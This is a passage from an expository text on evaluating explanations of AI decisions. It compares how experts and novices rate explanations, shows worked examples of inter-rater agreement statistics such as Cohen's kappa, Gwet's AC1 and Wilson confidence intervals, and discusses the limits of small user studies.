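None of these people can tell whether the explanation is faithful just by reading it, and neither could the legal expert in the human-rights study, but the engineer knows which test would check this.

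### Circular explanations and irrelevant brain science

To test whether experts judge explanations better than novices do, researchers need explanations they already know are bad. Such explanations are hard to produce for machine-learning decisions, because often nobody knows the true reason for a decision. Psychologists can produce them more easily by taking a well-understood finding and deliberately writing a bad explanation of it.

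In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) compared how experts and novices rated good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one just repeated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Each explanation also had a version with an added statement that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. That statement doesn't explain why the effect happens.

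Eighty-one novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class, and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when it was added. The students' ratings suggest that taking a course in neuroscience is not enough to stop irrelevant neuroscience from making a bad explanation more satisfying, although 22 students are too few to be sure.

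The 2008 study analysed each group separately, and its procedure varied slightly between them. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, put people with different levels of expertise into a single online experiment to test directly whether expertise changed the ratings. Each participant saw up to four explanations, good and bad, with and without neuroscience. The 430 participants gave 1,624 ratings.

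Väth and colleagues found that expertise weakened the effect of irrelevant neuroscience on ratings (p < 0.001), as they had expected. They also expected the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations to be wider among experts than novices, but found no significant difference. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference on a scale from −3 to +3. Some experts with years of academic work gave the bad explanations two or three points.

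Expertise therefore helped people ignore a distraction, but it did not clearly help them notice when an explanation explained nothing. A domain expert rating a circular explanation of a loan refusal could have the same difficulty. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts overestimate how well they understand their own field. Experts may also fill in the missing reason from memory and rate the explanation as if it had included that reason.

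The study's measure of expertise may have hidden a real difference, though. It had six levels, which ran from no high-school diploma, through a general degree and a degree in natural sciences, to a university post in neuroscience or a related field. The lower steps add schooling but no neuroscience, yet the analysis counted each step as the same increase in expertise. Only 84 of the 430 participants had a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field.

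Another study gives some reason to think that advanced training does help. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or in philosophy judged scientific explanations. Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. That gap of 2.19 points is about three times the gap in the replication, but the comparison is rough because the two studies recruited different people.

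Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,800 participants, and found that irrelevant neuroscience had a small but highly significant influence on lay people. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing an explanation was or gave a verdict as jurors. Studies of AI explanations often ask about satisfaction and understanding, so irrelevant but impressive content could easily inflate their scores.

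Adding neuroscience to an explanation also makes it longer, and the length might account for the appeal. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this with 322 people and found that length and neuroscience each raised satisfaction independently. In a further experiment, 255 people compared good and bad explanations directly and generally picked the good ones. Novices may do better when they compare two explanations than when they rate one alone.

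Ratings can depend as much on the material as on who rates it. In the online replication, average ratings varied about as much across the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. Väth and colleagues also report a classroom exercise in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the same finding. They rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest, but results varied so much from year to year that this pattern stabilized only after about 400 ratings.

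### Numbers that only some raters can read

Numbers in explanations of AI decisions can impress people, as brain scans do. Two studies compared numerical explanations of robots' behaviour with explanations in ordinary language. The robots had learned their behaviour through reinforcement learning, and the numbers were Q-values. A Q-value is a program's estimate of how much reward it will collect in the long run if it takes a certain action now. The program picks the action with the highest Q-value.

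In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) showed paid online workers a robot's situation before and after a move, such as a turn to the right on the way to a table. The explanation gave either the move's Q-value, 0.621, or its probability of reaching the table, 89.7%. The workers rated how useful the explanation was from 0 to 10.

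After Cruz and colleagues excluded people who had rushed through the survey, 183 participants remained. Of these, 33 reported professional experience in machine learning and 150 did not. The published comparison instead groups participants by how they rated their own expertise from 0 to 10. It counts the 22 people who chose 8 or more as experts and the 84 who chose 2 or less as novices, and leaves out everyone in between.

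| Explanation | Self-rated experts (22) | Self-rated novices (84) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 7.33 | 1.94 |
| Probability of success | 8.36 | 7.56 |

Cruz and colleagues did not test whether the groups differed significantly, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of more than five points. What makes the gap interesting is that the two explanations could contain the same information. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used to estimate the probability of success calculates it from the Q-value:

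P ≈ ½ · log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

Here Q is the Q-value and R is the total reward for finishing the task. The method limits the result to between 0 and 1. If R is 1, a Q-value of 0.621 gives a probability of 0.897, which matches the 89.7% in the example. The novices liked much the same content when it was given as a probability, so their low ratings for Q-values mostly reflected the format.

The experts' high ratings for Q-values are harder to defend. A single Q-value can't explain a choice, because the reader needs to know whether the other actions had lower ones. Half of the explanations gave only the chosen action's value, and the other half also gave an alternative's. Experts rated the Q-value explanations 7.41 with one value and 7.26 with two, although someone applying knowledge of reinforcement learning would have had good reason to prefer two. The experts may have been rewarding familiar terms,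 or some of them may have known less than they thought.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) used more than self-ratings to form its two groups. The AI group had 96 students on a university AI course who had passed a knowledge test and recently taken exams on reinforcement learning. The other group had 83 online crowdworkers with no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education level.

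All participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves. One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language, one only announced them, as in "I will move right", and one showed unlabelled Q-values. Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired and how much they deserved another chance after failing.

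Overall, both groups favoured the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed more about the other two. The crowdworkers ranked announcements above numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference among the three robots. The students ranked numbers above announcements for intelligence, even though they found the numbers harder to understand. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of giving the numbers a higher rank were 2.15 times the crowdworkers'.

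Participants also explained their rankings in writing. Many students took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work and expected to use them to find faults. Some crowdworkers reasoned that anything so hard to understand must come from a higher intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues call both groups' faith in the numbers unwarranted. Q-values show which action the program rated highest but not how it arrived at that rating. Although the students had training in machine learning, only a small minority worked out that the highest number marked the chosen action.

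Still, the students' instinct had some basis, because the numbers came from the calculation that chose the robots' moves. A separate text generator wrote the popular reasons, imitating a person thinking aloud while making the same moves. Participants did not know this, and the students' training gave them no way to discover it from the videos. None of the ranking questions covered how the explanations related to the robots' decisions.

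In a study of simpler explanations, people's self-rated experience with AI did not predict how well they thought they understood the system, how well they did on a test of understanding, or how much they trusted it. The study, *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), had 149 people review online comments that software had classed as toxic or non-toxic, with the most influential words highlighted.

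But hardly any of these participants were experts. On a scale from 0 to 10, nobody rated their AI experience above 6, and 95% chose between 1 and 4. Small differences in experience mattered little among these near-beginners, but specialists could still differ greatly from beginners. Highlighted words also take much less training to read than Q-values.

### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Researchers can isolate the effect of subject knowledge by having the same people judge one subject they know and another they don't. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) did this with handwritten digits. Its 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged classifications of 21 digits in the familiar 0–9 form and 21 in the script of Kannada, an Indian language. In each set, the classifier had labeled 12 digits correctly and nine incorrectly. Each classification came with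 three similar images from the training data as an explanation.

Before each set, participants saw a standard example of every digit. They then rated how much they agreed that a classification was correct and how helpful the explanation was.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right classifications recognised | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors recognised | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness when the classification was right (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
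| Helpfulness when it was wrong (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent when it was right | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds spent when it was wrong | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Participants missed most of the errors in the unfamiliar Kannada script, although they could compare each image with a standard example and with the three images in the explanation. They knew what a typical digit looked like, but not how much it could vary before it became a different digit. Similarly, a novice reading about a refused loan may know that high debt counts against an applicant without knowing how much debt a lender would normally accept.

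Participants' knowledge of the subject affected their ratings. With familiar digits, they rated explanations of right classifications 1.28 points higher for helpfulness than explanations of wrong ones, compared with only 0.66 points higher with Kannada digits. All participants saw explanations, so the study can't show whether the similar images helped them.

The ratings of people who knew the digits followed the correctness of the decision more closely. This does not necessarily make them better judges of the explanations, because the same method had selected the similar images throughout. Expertise could strengthen the link that Pafla and colleagues found between the correctness of an answer and ratings of its explanation, because experts notice more wrong answers.

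Participants also completed questionnaires on trust and satisfaction after each set. Neither measure differed significantly between the two scripts, even though participants caught far fewer errors in one of them.

### Journalists and crowdworkers

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, compared domain experts with lay people on a task closer to real work. They had 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers judge the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with the verdict of a simulated AI. The researchers made six of the AI's verdicts right and two wrong.

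Participants saw one of three versions. The first gave only the AI's verdict, the second added highlighted passages and a readability score, and the third added a written explanation. People prepared all the highlights and written explanations to stand in for the output of an ideal system. Only 8 to 10 journalists saw each version, compared with at least 132 crowdworkers.

Working alone, the journalists were right 88% of the time and the crowdworkers 73%. With the AI, the crowdworkers improved to 82%, but the journalists reached only 89%. Journalists were also much less likely than crowdworkers to accept the AI's two wrong verdicts.

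Crowdworkers and journalists differed less in their ratings than in their performance. After each item, participants rated how useful and understandable the explanation was. Crowdworkers gave significantly higher ratings than journalists only in the version that had no explanation. This version was effectively an empty control, and the journalists' lower ratings of it resemble the fraud analysts' lower ratings of sham explanations. When there were highlights or written explanations to judge, the groups' ratings did not differ significantly, though with so few journalists the study could easily have missed a difference.

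Journalists also rated the versions with explanations as significantly more useful than the version without, although the AI barely improved their accuracy. They had little room to improve because their accuracy was already 88%. They may have valued something the study didn't measure, such as a quicker way to check a claim. But a developer who saw only their ratings might have expected a larger gain in accuracy.

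These experiments on AI explanations date from 2022 to 2024, and none used text from a current language model. Almost anyone can read fluent generated text, so it removes the difficulty that made Q-values unpopular with novices. That could bring experts' and novices' ratings closer together, as the probability wording did in the robot study. But novices would still lack the knowledge to catch an error, so similar ratings would be poor evidence that the two groups judge equally well.

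### Other reasons why the groups differ

Ford and Keane can with some confidence attribute the difference in their results to knowledge, because the same people judged both scripts. The other studies compared different people, who differed in more than their knowledge.

Experts might do better because they are more motivated and try harder. Students who have just passed an exam on reinforcement learning may enjoy puzzling over a robot's numbers, whereas a crowdworker may just want to finish. The digits study is some evidence that effort isn't the full explanation, because participants spent as long on errors in unfamiliar Kannada digits as on errors in familiar ones and still caught far fewer.

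Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, discuss several prior beliefs that could also make neuroscience attractive to novices. People may think the mind is separate from the brain, so evidence of a connection surprises them. They may regard psychology as unscientific and welcome anything that sounds more rigorous. Or they may generally prefer explanations from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry for a question about biology.

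In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, irrelevant language from a more fundamental science also raised ratings in other fields, which supports the general preference. The effect was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to explanations of psychology. In the 2018 study, 82 people chose suitable methods for investigating questions in five sciences. They mostly picked methods from the field itself or from the next more fundamental one, which is sensible. Novices may therefore misjudge explanations by applying a reasonable rule where it doesn't fit.

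Training can create such beliefs as well as correct them. The AI students had learned that numbers help find faults in programs, and they assumed the same of numbers whose meaning they didn't know. Weisberg and colleagues also mention an experiment in which bogus mathematical terms led people to rate research abstracts more highly.

Experts may also just be stricter. A journalist who rates every explanation one point lower than a crowdworker does is no better at telling good ones from bad. Strictness alone can't explain the neuroscience results, because it would have lowered ratings with and without the brain scans by a similar amount, and expertise changed the difference between them. Strictness might still explain why journalists gave lower ratings to the version without explanations.

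Recruitment may also have affected the ratings. The journalists came through media outlets that worked with the research institute, and the crowdworkers came from an online platform. In the robot study by Cruz and colleagues, both groups came from the same platform, but participants judged their own expertise. People who rate themselves generously may rate explanations generously too. This could explain why experts gave both kinds of explanation higher scores than novices did, but it is unlikely to explain why the gap was five points for one kind and less than one point for the other.

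Self-ratings can also fail to measure the skill in question. Schmitt and colleagues asked participants to rate their own media literacy, such as their ability to evaluate sources. Crowdworkers with high scores, working on their own, were about as accurate as those with low scores, and journalists were more accurate than crowdworkers with similar scores.

A study could separate most of these influences by having credit officers and physicians each rate explanations of both loan decisions and diagnoses, including some deliberately bad explanations. If credit officers are just stricter or more diligent, they should be so in both fields. If knowledge makes the difference, each group should be better at spotting the bad explanations in its own field.

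### When novices are the right judges

Most people who receive an explanation for a refused loan are neither credit officers nor engineers. A bank that wants to know whether its explanations make sense to applicants should ask applicants, because experts can only guess what applicants will understand.

Experts are likely to misjudge what novices will understand, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their knowledge. Someone who knows a fact that half of all people know might guess that 80% know it. A credit officer who has used the term "debt-to-income ratio" for 20 years may no longer notice that it needs explaining. In the robot study, a developer who consulted only the self-rated experts would have concluded that Q-values made good explanations, but novices found them nearly useless. Ehsan and colleagues report that developers tend to design explanations as if for people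 like themselves.

Applicants are also the right judges of whether an explanation is sufficient for their own purposes. If a credit officer disagrees, the two are judging the explanation against different needs, so the applicant's answer is not a less informed version of the officer's.

An applicant has some expertise in one aspect of correctness, because she will probably notice at once if the letter misstates her debt. A credit officer would have to look up the figure. An engineer who tested the model might find that it used the number it received, and not discover that the number was wrong.

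Unlike a real applicant, a novice crowdworker who reads an invented loan application has no debts at stake and no records to compare with the letter. Crowdworkers can show whether people without training understand the wording, but they have to imagine what an applicant would want to know. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, where participants rated how useful explanations were for tasks they had not carried out.

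An explanation's intended users aren't necessarily qualified to judge more than its clarity. A loan applicant who finds the bank's letter clear may not know whether lenders normally refuse people with her income and debt, so she could accept a mistaken refusal, much as the crowdworkers often followed the AI when it was wrong.

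## Agreement between raters and what disagreement means

A group's average rating doesn't show whether its members would rate the same explanation the same way. Suppose one credit officer says that a bank's letter about a refused loan is sufficient, and a colleague with the same training says it is insufficient. The result depends on which of them the researchers asked. A rating is reliable if another rater, or the same rater on another day, would give the same rating.

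Ratings must be reliable to be valid, because raters who contradict each other can't all be right. But reliable ratings can still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two observers of an event can share a prejudice and both be mistaken. If the bank's model refused the applicant because of her postcode, a hundred credit officers could still wrongly agree that "low income and high debt" was the correct explanation.

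Raters can also agree because of how researchers recruited them or ran the study. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for, in which case nobody else could reproduce their ratings from the written instructions. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that experts with similar backgrounds can amplify each other's biases, and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments that may happen to match.

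Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, measured how consistently people judge explanations over time and how much they agree with each other. Four people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer in one sentence, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four read all the explanations without names attached and said whether each made sense for its answer. They upheld 89% of their own explanations. For 83% of the explanations, at least two of the other three raters said the explanation made sense. Some of the raters' changes of mind may have been improvements, since they could now read the others' reasoning.

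One text in the study said that a newspaper's price for an item might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. A rater thought this contradicted the statement that the item could cost as much as $5, and explained that the text said 5 or 6 cents, not $5. But a minimum price of 5 or 6 cents doesn't rule out a maximum of $5. The rater later rejected their own explanation, though two of the other three raters accepted it.

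### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of explanations to which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but raters who answer without reading will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own overall share of yes answers but answered independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

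Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 explanations is sufficient, and then do the same for another 100.

| | Mostly yes | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 46 |
| Only rater A says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 1 | 45 |
| Percentage agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 89.6% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.82 |

In the "mostly yes" set, rater A says yes to 94 explanations and rater B to 95. By chance, both would say yes to 0.94 × 0.95 of them and no to 0.06 × 0.05, so the expected agreement, P_e, is 0.896. The observed agreement is 0.91, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or 0.13. In the evenly split set, the raters say yes to 50 and 51 explanations, so P_e is 0.50. The observed agreement is again 0.91, but kappa is (0.91 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.82.

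Kappa differs so much between the two sets because the raters so rarely say no in the "mostly yes" set. Rater A rejects six explanations there and rater B rejects five, with only one in common. In the evenly split set, they reject 50 and 49, with 45 in common. Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa on the grounds that when one answer is very common, people can agree most of the time without distinguishing between cases at all, so agreement should be judged on the rare answer.

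Low kappas also occur alongside high agreement in practice. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people scored the form of summaries of court judgments. They gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was zero for some sets of items because one rater gave the same answer every time. If rater A always says yes and rater B says yes to 97 explanations out of 100, observed and expected agreement are both 97%, so kappa is zero. Rater A's answers don't show whether they read every explanation carefully or read none of them.

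### Gwet's coefficient and its critics

The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every answer as a guess. Gwet assumes instead that raters guess on some items, as if flipping a coin, and are certain about the rest. Nobody can observe which answers were guesses, so Gwet estimates their number from how evenly the answers split, on the reasoning that an even split may be a sign of guessing. The resulting coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

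P_e = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of yes answers. In the "mostly yes" set, π is 0.945, so P_e is only 0.104 and AC1 is 0.90. In the evenly split set, AC1 is 0.82, the same as kappa.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. In their study, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, including by whether each trial assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. On that question, all three agreed on 48 trials (84%), with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. Zec and colleagues considered the kappa misleading, but it seems reasonable given their published totals. One evaluator never answered "community", and the other two gave that answer for nine trials between them but agreed on only one of the nine.

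For another question, about trial design, AC1 was 0.78 and kappa was 0.23. Zec and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual one. Novices who accept every fluent explanation could produce the same pattern, and AC1 would make their ratings look reliable.

In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) trace the problem to the term 2π(1 − π), the probability that two independent raters would disagree if each said yes with probability π. As answers become more lopsided, that probability falls and AC1 rises, even though agreement by chance has become more likely. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and never say no to the same one. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest figure possible with so many yes answers, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

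The same weakness affects the "mostly yes" set. If one rater had ticked yes at random for 94% of the explanations and the other for 95%, their AC1 would have been about 0.88, barely below their actual 0.90. Vach and Gerke also object to describing AC1 values with the labels that researchers use for kappa, such as "substantial", because AC1 is usually higher.

A practical advantage of AC1 is that it can be more stable than kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa when multiple raters gave yes/no answers. Kappa can be very unstable with lopsided data, and Zec and colleagues report a confidence interval from −1 to 1 for the question about individuals and communities. But AC1 estimates something else, so its stability doesn't show whether raters can recognise a bad explanation.

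Competent raters can still have a low kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's criticism of kappa with the position of Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is very difficult to achieve when the cases are much alike. If 95 of 100 explanations are good, even careful raters have few chances to show they can spot a bad one. Adding sham explanations until there are enough bad ones to test the raters is a better remedy than changing the coefficient. Researchers should also publish the counts for all four combinations of two raters' yes-or-no ratings, so readers can see how often both raters said no.

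### Disagreement as error or as variation

When agreement is low, a researcher can try to eliminate the disagreement or learn from it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under the prescriptive approach, raters apply one standard, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. Disagreement is part of the result under the descriptive approach, because raters give their own views.

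Röttger and colleagues tested how much the choice of instructions matters by having 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three sets of instructions and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
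| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines produced much higher agreement, but a short definition didn't help. A researcher who puts a one-line definition of "sufficient" above a rating question therefore shouldn't expect raters to apply the same standard. The legal experts in the human-rights study needed twelve pilot cases to work out their definitions.

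The agreement score of 0.78 shows that people could apply the guidelines consistently, but it is little evidence that the guidelines define hate speech well. Similarly, if raters followed a guideline that every explanation citing at least two financial facts is sufficient, kappa would be high, but applicants might still find the explanations useless.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that treating disagreement as noise wrongly assumes that there is always one true answer. People can also disagree because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues apply this argument to explanations. Two people may judge the same post differently because of their backgrounds and values, and give different reasons. A researcher who compares a model's explanation with only one person's could therefore penalise it for expressing another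 reasonable view.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum between these views, and questions about explanations fall at different points on it. Whether the applicant owes €15,000 is a matter of fact, so a rater who disagrees with the records has made an error. Whether the letter gives her enough information depends on what she wants to know, and two applicants could reasonably give different answers. Whether the letter is faithful has a right answer, but raters can't find it by discussing the letter until they agree.

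It can be hard to tell error from variation even with good data. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate several sources of disagreement:

- the item is difficult or ambiguous, as when a letter mentions "recent debts" without dates;
- a rater has a stable tendency, such as being strict about everything;
- a rater is tired or distracted that day;
- raters interpret the item differently and would do so again.

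They applied this approach to the yes/no judgments that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected. Their model estimated how much the chance of a yes varied with the item, the writer of the explanation, the judge, and the pairing of writer and judge. Judges accounted for slightly more variance (1.16) than items (0.94), and writers for almost none (0.02). By these estimates, a fairly lenient judge would accept about 97% of explanations for a typical item, and a fairly strict one about 77%. The figures are rough because there were only four judges, but a gap that large could easily exceed the difference between two explanation methods. If different people rate each method, researchers could blame a method for low ratings that came from strict raters.

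Some pairs of people also accepted each other's explanations more or less often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence, but not proof, of real differences in interpretation. Two people might agree because they use the same faulty shortcut, or one cluster of raters might consist of specialists and another of novices. In the second case, treating both clusters' views as equally valid would preserve a mistake.

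### Quality within a group of users

Schuff and colleagues call explanation quality "intersubjective", a position between a single standard for everyone and a separate one for each person. A perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English, but Spanish speakers can still judge whether it is clear. Every evaluation therefore applies only to a particular group of users, and within a suitable group, researchers can assess quality objectively. They mention the common division into developers, domain experts and lay users, and suggest that finer divisions could improve evaluation.

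Applicants are the right judges of whether a letter is clear and sufficient for applicants. Averaging their ratings with those of credit officers would make little sense, because the result would not represent either group.

Deciding what makes a group suitable is difficult. The four raters in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, who were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, had similar training but still differed in strictness. If a researcher kept dividing raters into smaller groups until each group agreed, the sorting would have produced the agreement. Researchers should therefore define the groups before collecting ratings, based on what people know and what they need the explanation for. They should also measure agreement within each group, since a group's average means little if its members are answering different questions.

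### Sorting explanations by who accepts them

In *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)*, Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo (2022) propose categorizing each counterfactual explanation by whether a domain expert and a novice each agree or disagree with it.

| Who accepts it | Category | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Generalized | The system records a positive evaluation |
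| Expert only | Specialized | The novice gets help with the concepts and can try changing the inputs |
| Novice only | Invalid | The system provides a revised explanation |
| Neither | False | Researchers examine and reform the method |

Suffian and colleagues proposed the scheme but didn't test it with raters. Its approach to one kind of disagreement is sensible, though. If an expert accepts an explanation that a novice can't follow, the novice may need a simpler version, and averaging their ratings would hide this.

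The "invalid" category fits cases where a novice lacks the knowledge to see a flaw. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a lay reader who finds a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor recognises that the reasoning is flawed. Suppose a model recommends an antibiotic and gives "viraemia" as the reason. The word may impress the patient, but the doctor knows it means a virus in the blood, which an antibiotic won't treat. The doctor's objection should outweigh the patient's approval, and nobody should act on the recommendation until someone has checked it.

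The same rule fails if the bank truthfully tells the loan applicant that the model would have approved her at a different postcode. She understands and accepts this explanation. The credit officer rejects it because no competent lender would refuse a loan for that reason. That is correct about lending, but the model did use the postcode. The scheme still labels the explanation invalid and calls for a revision. If the new version cites her income and debt, both may accept it. The scheme would then have replaced a faithful explanation with a false one and put the false one in its best category.

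Suffian and colleagues' own example of an invalid explanation has a similar problem. The expert vetoes the explanation because the model's decision was wrong, and the system then revises the explanation. But an accurate explanation of a bad decision should look bad to an expert. The model needs fixing, and a more acceptable explanation could make its fault harder to find. The same applies to the antibiotic explanation if the model really did base its recommendation on the virus.

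The scheme also depends on reliable ratings. If an expert accepted 90% of 100 explanations at random and a novice accepted 80% at random, then on average 72 would count as generalized, 18 as specialized, 8 as invalid and 2 as false, even if all 100 were equally good. With several raters in each group, researchers would also need their own rule for how many must accept an explanation before it counts as accepted by the group, because the scheme doesn't provide one.

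If novices accept an explanation that an expert rejects, it is worth investigating because it may contain an error the novices missed. Before anyone revises the explanation, the expert should say whether they object to the decision, a stated fact, the reasoning or the description of the model, because each objection needs a different check.

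## What yes/no answers from a small group can establish

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that explains the decisions of a scheduler for hospital nurses. The scheduler follows written rules, such as each nurse's preferred days off, and is not trained on data. If a user asks why a nurse, Zelda, has February 3 off, the program reruns the scheduler with that day off forbidden and reports which rule the new schedule breaks. In this example, it broke the rule that Zelda's weekly days off should start on a Saturday.

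Twelve people answered the question "Does this explanation make sense?" about this explanation and one other. For each explanation, nine (75%) said yes. For the first, two others said yes but had needed to reread it, and one said no. For the second, the other three had all needed to reread it. Merhout and Inclezan conclude that their explanations usually make sense from the outset.

The second explanation had a flaw that these answers did not reveal. According to the explanation, if a nurse named Howard worked the day shift on February 8, "all possible schedules would violate policies". But the program had stopped searching after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found, so it had not ruled out a schedule that broke no rules. A note warned that other schedules might break different rules, but not that one might break none. Nobody said the explanation failed to make sense, and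 as text it did make sense.

*Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) describes another study, in which people chose between paired texts. The study used 58 reviews in which users of the Spotify app were confused about something. For each review, four engineers from an industrial automation company wrote a requirement (a statement of what the app must explain) and an explanation for users, and ChatGPT wrote another of each. Eight other engineers from the company then chose between the requirements, and 14 users chose between the explanations, without knowing who or what had written them. The engineers chose the human version 296 times out of 464 (64%), and the users 447 times out of 812 (55%).

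Participants also gave reasons for their choices. One option was correctness, which the researchers defined as factual accuracy, "or perceived correctness if domain knowledge is lacking". The participants were friends, relatives and contacts of the researchers, and they didn't need to know how Spotify works internally. The engineers who wrote the human versions were not Spotify developers, and ChatGPT had only what it had learned in training. A participant who chose an explanation for its correctness was therefore mostly reporting that it sounded plausible.

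Groups of this size are common. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026) used 17 raters, and the fact-checking study described earlier used 12. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

### The range around a percentage

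The 75% describes 12 people. Researchers usually want to know the true rate, the share of all intended users who would say yes. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for it. If researchers repeated a survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

The formula in most textbooks is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of raters. For nine out of 12, it gives 0.75 ± 0.245, or about 51% to 99%. This suggests that a majority of users would say yes.

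But the textbook formula is unreliable for small groups. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often its intervals contain the true rate. With 12 raters and a true rate of 50%, they do so only 85% of the time. For 40 people or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval. The Wilson interval is

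[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For nine out of 12:

1. z² is 3.84, so z²/2n is 0.160 and z²/n is 0.320.
2. The middle of the interval is (0.75 + 0.160) / 1.320, or 0.689.
3. The square root is √(0.0156 + 0.0067), or 0.149.
4. The distance to each end is 1.96 × 0.149 / 1.320, or 0.222.
5. The interval runs from 0.47 to 0.91.

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%, so half of all users might find the explanation hard to follow at first. If half did, a group of 12 would still split nine to three or more unevenly, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

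A unanimous result also leaves uncertainty. If ten out of ten raters say yes, the textbook formula gives a 95% interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is none. A more realistic lower limit is about 69%. If 69% of all users would say yes, the chance that ten randomly chosen users all say yes is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4%, which is roughly the 2.5% cutoff for a 95% interval. (The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher lower limit of 72%.) Ten out of ten is good evidence that most users would say yes, but almost a third might still say no.

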